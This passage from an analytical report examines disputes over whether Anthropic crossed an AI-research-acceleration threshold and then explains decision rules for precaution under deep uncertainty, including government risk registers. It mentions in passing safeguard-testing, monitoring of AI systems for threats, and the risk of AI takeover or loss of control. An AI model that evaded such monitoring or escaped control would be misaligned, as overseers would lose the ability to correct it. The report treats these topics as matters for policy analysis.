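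The employees METR interviewed did not agree on a cause either. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Such a speedup may not accelerate research by the same factor, because someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon can still wait weeks for a training run.

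### Disputes about words, data and hidden evidence

Within three months, Anthropic, METR and Cotra had published five verdicts on the threshold, several of which answered different questions.

| Verdict from | Published | What it was about | Had the threshold been met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | 14 August | Models as of 15 July | Acceleration below a factor of two |
| METR's review | 5 November | The same models | Plausibly, though most researchers leaned against |
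| Cotra | 6 November | Progress up to October | Yes |
| Anthropic's system card | 9 November | Mythos 5.2 alone | No, but uncertain |
| Anthropic's filing | 10 November | Expected models and the overall rate of progress | Yes |

Cotra read the policy alongside METR's public assessment and concluded that both main conditions held: progress had about doubled, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. The conclusion does not contradict METR's review, because the two considered dates three months apart and progress continued in between. Cotra also warned that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

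Other differences come from the wording of the test. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended rate. The fastest rate within a period is at least as high as the period's average. If AI contributed little before October 2025, the policy's ratio would therefore be equal to or lower than METR's on the same data.

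METR's central estimates also show how much the meaning of "the rate we'd expect" matters. Suppose the old rate was 10 points a year and the new one is 20. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, other factors account for 2 of the extra 10 points, and progress without AI would now be 12 points a year. The current rate is then double the old rate but only 1.67 times today's rate without AI. Someone could therefore accept both of METR's central estimates and still deny that Anthropic had observed the required doubling. To settle the matter, Cotra and that sceptic would need a ruling on the policy's wording rather than more data. Under the policy, such rulings are made by Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, who is one of the company's founders.

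The policy also refers to AI's "aggregate capabilities", while METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, whose results are easier to check. AP (2026) left out this qualification when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run. If so, an index made mostly of checkable tasks would overstate the acceleration that matters for self-improvement.

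More data could settle some of the other disputes. Results from several more models would show whether the steeper trend continues, and controlled comparisons of teams with and without AI could improve on the guess of 80 percent. The data surprised even well-informed forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the automation of AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is a reason to watch for early signs of acceleration, but also to be wary of a determination that rests on forecasts.

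Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its forecasts for future models, which bear directly on whether acceleration will continue. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the argument, but it would let other experts judge whether METR had interpreted it well.

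Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers speed up. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could make the feared acceleration worse. But this concern does not require keeping the evidence from everyone outside the company, and Mowshowitz supported a proposal that Congress subpoena it. Meanwhile, METR noted that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

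### What the determination changed

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The company's plan for this level includes ambitious security research and keeping records of all critical AI development, which AI could search for threats from staff and AI systems. It also includes systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and in-house testers who are better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Some of this work began long before November, and Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects by April. The policy does not set a deadline for finishing the rest once the threshold is met.

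Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. At this level, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer should also show that its own staff, including its chief executive, could not misuse the models in this way. Anthropic has not promised to meet these standards unilaterally.

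Anthropic's firmer promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It would struggle to show such a lead over OpenAI, whose models had recently beaten Anthropic's on some tests. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. That evidence would be just as hard to obtain.

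The determination could also trigger the outside review that Anthropic must obtain for some heavily redacted risk reports, but only if a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based the determination on its expectations and overall pace, and the day before, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. It could therefore argue that none of its models has triggered the review. METR's reviews make this gap less serious for now, but Anthropic could use it later.

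Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and its implications, and that more reports would follow. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before. Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but a pause in releases after 10 November would not by itself show that the threshold caused it.

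Anthropic's policy requires a risk report at least every six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. The company must explain in that report whether it believes it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether its precautions meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

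## How can precautions be chosen when neither the hazard nor its probability is settled?

People with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether AI progress at Anthropic had doubled, but the company still had to decide how much to spend protecting its models. Health ministries and electricity companies make similar decisions while experts dispute what a hazard is and how likely it is.

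Researchers call this situation *deep uncertainty*. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system interact, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. It covers everything in Stirling's grid except what he called risk. With advanced AI, people disagree on all three points: whether a capable model would pursue goals of its own, how likely that is to end in catastrophe, and how bad it would be to lose control of a world in which everyone was rich. They can still list plausible futures, as i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* points out, but they cannot rank them by likelihood or importance.

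A planner can choose the option with the smallest possible regret, test a plan against many futures, or follow a rule that requires precaution before there is proof.

### General or specific protection?

A hypothetical government's advisers interpret "dangerous AI" in three ways. Under interpretation A, it is a model that helps people make biological weapons. Under B, it is a model that breaks into the computers behind essential services. Under C, it is an office assistant that does no unusual harm. Without precautions, the loss is, say, $100 billion if A or B is right and zero if C is right.

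The government can buy general capacity, such as spare hospital beds, emergency stocks and trained response teams. This costs 10 and cuts the loss by 60 percent under either A or B. It can instead fund a specific countermeasure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. This costs 5 and cuts the loss by 90 percent under A, but does nothing under B. The total cost of each choice is the price of the precaution plus the remaining loss.

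| Total cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Specific countermeasure | 15 | 105 | 5 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 0 |

*Regret* is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in the same circumstances. Under A, the specific countermeasure has the lowest cost, 15, so a government that bought general capacity has a regret of 35.

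| Regret | A | B | C | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity | 35 | 0 | 10 | **35** |
| Specific countermeasure | 0 | 55 | 5 | **55** |
| Neither | 85 | 50 | 0 | **85** |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the *minimax regret* rule in 1951. It selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is general capacity. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists it among several cautious rules, including *maximin*, which compares only the worst outcome of each option. Maximin also selects general capacity, but it ranks doing nothing (a worst-case loss of 100) above the specific countermeasure (105). That seems wrong, because the countermeasure would reduce the loss by 85 under A and add only 5 otherwise.

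The government did not have to decide which reading was right, but its choice of precaution depends on which options it considered. It could buy both precautions for 15. If the countermeasure prevents 90 percent of the loss under A and general capacity removes 60 percent of the rest, the total costs are 19, 55 and 15. The maximum regret falls to 15, well below that of either precaution alone.

Adding a bad option can also change which plan the rule selects. If plan X costs 20 in one future and 40 in another, and plan Y costs 45 and 10, their maximum regrets are 30 and 25, so the rule selects Y. Suppose someone then proposes plan Z, which costs nothing in the first future and 200 in the second. Nobody would adopt Z, but its zero cost in the first future raises Y's regret there to 45, while X's maximum stays at 30, so the rule now selects X. An official who wants X therefore has a reason to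 propose Z.

### How likely does the hazard have to be?

Minimax regret also ignores probability, so it would recommend general capacity even if C were almost certain. A planner who has at least a rough idea of the odds can compare expected costs instead. Let q be the chance that either A or B is right. General capacity has an expected cost of 10 + 40q, and doing nothing has an expected cost of 100q. General capacity is cheaper if

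10 + 40q < 100q, or q > 1/6.

Advisers who disagree completely about the hazard can still agree on the precaution, because only the combined chance matters. An adviser who gives A a 20 percent chance and dismisses B should support general capacity, and so should one who dismisses A and gives B 20 percent.

The specific countermeasure requires less confidence than general capacity because it is cheap and works well, but that confidence has to be in A. It beats doing nothing if the chance of A exceeds 1 in 18 (5/90). General capacity beats the countermeasure only if the chance of B exceeds 1/12 plus half the chance of A. If A has a 20 percent chance, for example, B needs more than about 18 percent. The government therefore has to take a position on the readings to choose between the two precautions, but not to choose between general capacity and doing nothing.

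People whose estimates fall on opposite sides of the one-in-six threshold will still choose differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave existential catastrophe a 20 percent chance and the sceptics gave it 0.12 percent. If they gave A or B the same chances, the concerned group would buy general capacity and the sceptics would not. At a chance of 1 percent, general capacity has an expected cost of 10.4, compared with 1 for doing nothing. Minimax regret is a reasonable rule for a government that cannot defend even a rough estimate, but a government with good evidence that the chance is far below one in six should use that evidence.

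### Testing a plan against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* to find plans that do tolerably well across many futures, rather than best in the one that looks most likely. Lempert (2019) warns in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that relying on predictions in a fast-changing world can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Analysts using the method start with a proposed plan, instead of the usual forecast followed by a search for the best response. They use a computer to find the futures in which the plan fails, and then revise it. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* suggests asking what distinguishes those futures from the ones in which the plan succeeds.

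Lempert and David Groves tried this with a water agency east of Los Angeles. They ran its long-term plan through several hundred simulated futures and found that it did badly mainly when three things coincided: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced the water available from elsewhere, and less rain than expected soaked into the ground. The agency's managers could then consider whether to accept this weakness, and what to add to the plan if they saw such conditions developing, without having to agree on how likely a dry future was.

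If the other figures stay fixed, general capacity has a smaller maximum regret than the specific countermeasure only if it cuts the loss under B by more than 40 percent. Officials can investigate whether it would by running exercises to see how well hospitals and response teams work during a cyberattack, which will teach them more than further discussion of how to define AGI.

The method has limits. A plan that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures does not have a 90 percent chance of success, because analysts chose which futures to simulate. Someone also has to decide what counts as "tolerably well", and the method needs a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Water agencies have good models of reservoirs, but *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) found little rigorous modelling of AI catastrophe. Even a test against a million simulated AI futures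 can miss the one that matters if nobody has modelled how it would happen.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

Under a *precautionary principle*, people should act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. Asbestos is a standard example used to argue for such a principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible but unproven harms, and by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

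Some versions of the precautionary principle demand much more than others. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that some stronger versions can require caution even when it fails a standard cost-benefit analysis.

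In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to weak versions of the principle, but argues that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until it is proven safe leaves sick people untreated. A government that halts an AI model because it might help a terrorist may also delay a vaccine. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and ignore others. They notice losses more than missed gains, trust nature too much, focus on vivid dangers, neglect probabilities and overlook the side effects of regulation.

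A principle that forbids any plan that could cost 50 or more rules out all four options in the government's table: general capacity, the specific countermeasure, both together, and neither.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a precautionary principle has to be adjusted to its context. Each version combines a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. It must also be proportionate, which Steel divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version does not recommend against its own precaution, and efficiency means that it favours cheaper precautions. The version that forbids any cost of 50 or more is inconsistent, so Steel would reject it. A version that forbids any cost above 60 permits general capacity, with or without the countermeasure, and efficiency then favours buying general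 capacity alone.

Steel answers the objection that every precautionary principle is paralysing. But someone still has to choose 60 rather than 50, and that choice determines the result. Sunstein's demand that people consider the risks on every side therefore still applies when they set the harm condition.

Rule-out assessments fit Steel's scheme well. When Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, the possible harm was a biological attack, the knowledge condition was that the company could not rule out that the model had the dangerous ability, and the precaution was a set of filters and security measures. This version is consistent, because the safeguards are unlikely to cause a comparable disaster. Consistency is harder to establish for a unilateral pause, because if Anthropic is right that pausing alone could make the world less safe, a principle that required the pause could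 also forbid it.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited precaution to cases where maximin makes sense. People must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The outcomes considered must also be realistic. Spending on hospital capacity may well meet these conditions. A permanent ban on advanced AI probably does not, because many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth they would give up. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture precaution and recommends a collection of practices like those navigators use. For example, a ship's captain may slow down, post a lookout and keep away from rocks without following a single rule for all three.

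Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic also answers an objection from the philosopher Neil Manson. Manson argues that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, the mere possibility that the precaution will cause a catastrophe is enough to forbid it. The philosopher Hopster finds broad agreement among scholars that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it justifies precaution. They agree less about which threats qualify. Toxicologists can look for a mechanism by which a chemical could damage a cell, but much of the dispute about AI takeover is over whether the scenario is realistic.

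The reason for being cautious also affects how long caution should last. Some people dislike acting on unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Others give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the second attitude is the better foundation for precaution. If so, a government should not drop its precautions against AI merely because forecasters have settled on a probability.

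### What governments put numbers on

Governments have to plan for dozens of hazards, and many do so by preparing for the consequences those hazards share. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

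The top likelihood score means a chance above 25 percent, and the next means 5 to 25 percent. Officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but of malicious acts over two, because threats from people can change quickly. This difference is easy to miss. If an attack has a 3 percent chance in two years and the rate stays constant, it has about a 7 percent chance in five years, enough to raise its score by one.

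The British register gives Disease X the maximum impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent, or roughly 1 to 6 percent a year. WHO did not assign a probability to its own Disease X entry. British officials could score theirs because they defined it by its outcome, a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill, so they did not need to identify the organism. The wide range is appropriate because the historical record is limited.

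The register's scores apply to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. This keeps hospitals from planning for those extremes, but it also means that adding up the register's catastrophic risks does not give the chance of human extinction.

AI has no separate position on the grid. The government classes it as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security or prosperity, and assesses it by a different method. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. The main register also includes AI as a contributor to other hazards, such as cyberattacks, which it makes faster and easier. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that an MP asked in February whether the next edition would include loss of control over AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis,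 replied that AI is classed as a chronic risk and that a separate government register of AI risks covers loss of control. Classing AI as chronic makes sense for its effects on jobs, but an AI system that escaped control could cause a sudden emergency, which is what the main register is for.

The UK government has acknowledged that no assessment can identify every risk. It therefore builds general capabilities to deal with effects such as mass casualties, contamination and the loss of essential services, whatever their cause. When a voltage surge blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025, people needed water, transport and working telephones long before engineers had explained the cause.

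The United States calls its version *all-hazards* planning. The National Preparedness Goal, whose second edition dates from 2015, lists 32 core capabilities, including public warning, mass care and the restoration of infrastructure. Local planners choose demanding but plausible disasters and set targets for handling them, such as sheltering 5,000 people within a day. They can work out how many beds such a disaster would require without estimating how likely it is. The goal's examples of major threats include pandemic influenza and cyberattacks but not AI. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy to replace the all-hazards approach with a "risk-informed" one, and called for a national risk register to quantify the dangers. Such a register could direct money to the largest known risks, but it would give planners less reason to prepare for hazards whose risk nobody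 can quantify.

Congress asked for an assessment of extreme risks when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Willis and colleagues at RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security, covering AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes over 30 years. They gave numerical estimates where geological and astronomical evidence supported them. An asteroid large enough to devastate the planet strikes about once in 10 million years. A supereruption occurs about once in 15,000 years, or about a 0.2 percent chance in 30 years. They found published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80 percent, and endorsed none of them.

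Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They reported surveys in which researchers gave medians of 2 to 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes, but treated these as a record of opinion. They did not make probabilities central because evidence on new hazards is sparse and asking experts does not make up for that. They also thought a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because a volcano and an AI system cause harm in such different ways.

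| | How it treats AI | What it quantifies | What it leaves unquantified |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2026 | A chronic risk that worsens other emergencies | Likelihood and impact of 95 risks and scenarios, including Disease X | The likelihood of an AI catastrophe as such |
| US preparedness goal, 2015 | Not among its main examples | Through local targets, the capacity each community needs | The likelihood of each disaster |
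| RAND assessment, 2024 | An amplifier of other risks, with deeply uncertain likelihood | How often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt | The likelihood of an AI catastrophe |

Willis and colleagues declined to put a number on the chance of a takeover, but they still judged how likely it was. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, which most readers will take to mean that the chance is low. That judgment predates most of the hacking ability and research acceleration that evaluators have since measured. In September 2026, RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* featured a paper on US strategy for superintelligence and said that a growing number of experts consider superintelligence possible.

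The assessment's weakest conclusion is that response and recovery are "not applicable" to AI. Willis and colleagues marked them this way because the possible paths to disaster are so uncertain. But they also argued that AI mainly amplifies existing dangers, such as pandemics and attacks on infrastructure. A hospital that can treat the victims of a natural epidemic can also treat the victims of one that AI helped someone start. Their own final chapter recommends a portfolio that includes measures useful against many hazards, such as government capacity and civil defence, because these may also help with surprises.

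MIT's expert study gave numerical estimates for every AI risk it considered. Saeri and colleagues also report that, for most risks, experts named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. A planner who distrusts the study's percentages can still use the list of sectors to decide where to test general capacity first.

### When the hazard disables the responders

General capacity helps only if the hazard doesn't disable it. In May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Ireland's health service shut down its whole network after criminals attacked its computers. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and full recovery took about four months. The extra beds that a health service buys for a pandemic are much less useful if doctors cannot see test results.

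If reading B describes an attack that also disables the response teams, general capacity does nothing under B and costs 110. Doing nothing then becomes the best choice under B, at 100. The maximum regret of general capacity is still 35, but that of the specific countermeasure falls from 55 to 5, so the countermeasure becomes the government's better choice. The case for general protection therefore depends on its working in the emergencies that planners understand least.

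Planners can reduce this weakness by treating their own responders as a target. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition of the register added cyberattacks on police systems and a failure like that of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The British guide tells infrastructure companies to consider whether their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time. An exercise can go further by removing the telephones, the staff database or the AI tools that responders use every day. Backup equipment should differ from the main equipment, or both may fail together, as Maersk's servers did.

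Response capacity can't help after human extinction, so the whole budget for that outcome has to go to prevention. Prevention usually requires a more specific idea of the mechanism than response does, but some preventive measures are still fairly general. Protecting a model's weights from theft helps against many kinds of misuse.

### When to stop spending

An open-ended hazard can justify almost any budget. With a loss of 100, general capacity was worth buying if the chance of that loss was above one in six. If someone imagines a loss of a million, the required chance falls to 1 in 60,000 (10 / 600,000). Minimax regret offers even less protection against exaggeration, because it depends on the size of the imagined loss but not on its probability. People can also keep reinterpreting an undefined hazard indefinitely, and each interpretation may seem to need its own countermeasure.

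A *stopping rule* sets in advance when to stop adding precautions. One kind limits which readings of the capability can justify them. Steel's version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes requires a scientifically plausible mechanism, so if nobody can explain step by step how the capability, on a given reading, could cause a disaster, that reading would justify funding research but not countermeasures.

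Another stopping rule compares the price of the next purchase with the loss it would prevent. The first 10 spent on general capacity cuts the loss from 100 to 40. A second 10 that removes 60 percent of the remainder saves 24, so it is worthwhile if the chance of A or B exceeds about 42 percent. A third would save only 9.6, less than its price, even if the hazard were certain, so the government should never buy it. If the loss were 1,000, the same rule would allow up to five purchases. Multiplying the feared loss by ten therefore raises the most that the government could justify spending only from 20 to 50. The rule works only if returns diminish and the loss has an upper limit. Where people consider the loss infinite, as some do with extinction, the government needs a fixed budget and should spend it where it expects to reduce the danger most.

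Spending can also continue endlessly because nobody can prove the absence of something undefined. A *review date* addresses this problem. Officials set a date to reconsider the programme and write down beforehand what evidence would lead them to expand, change or end it. London's plan for flooding on the Thames works this way. Engineers monitor the sea level and the condition of the defences, review the plan regularly, and expect to decide by 2040 how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier. They can avoid paying now for defences against the highest possible sea level and still strengthen the defences later if the evidence calls for it.

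The interval between risk reports has to suit the hazard. The 2022 Act calls for a new report on global catastrophic risk every ten years, which is reasonable for supervolcanoes but much too slow for AI. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months.

Reviews can also end a good precaution too soon. In 2006 California began a programme that bought mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and about 50 million respirator masks for a future pandemic. In 2011, short of money and with no severe pandemic in sight, the state stopped paying for their upkeep, which saved about $5.8 million a year. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, it had to look for ventilators and masks again. Like a reactor's clean record, five years without a severe pandemic were weak evidence that a rare danger had passed. Reviewers should therefore require new evidence before cutting a budget as well as before raising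 it.
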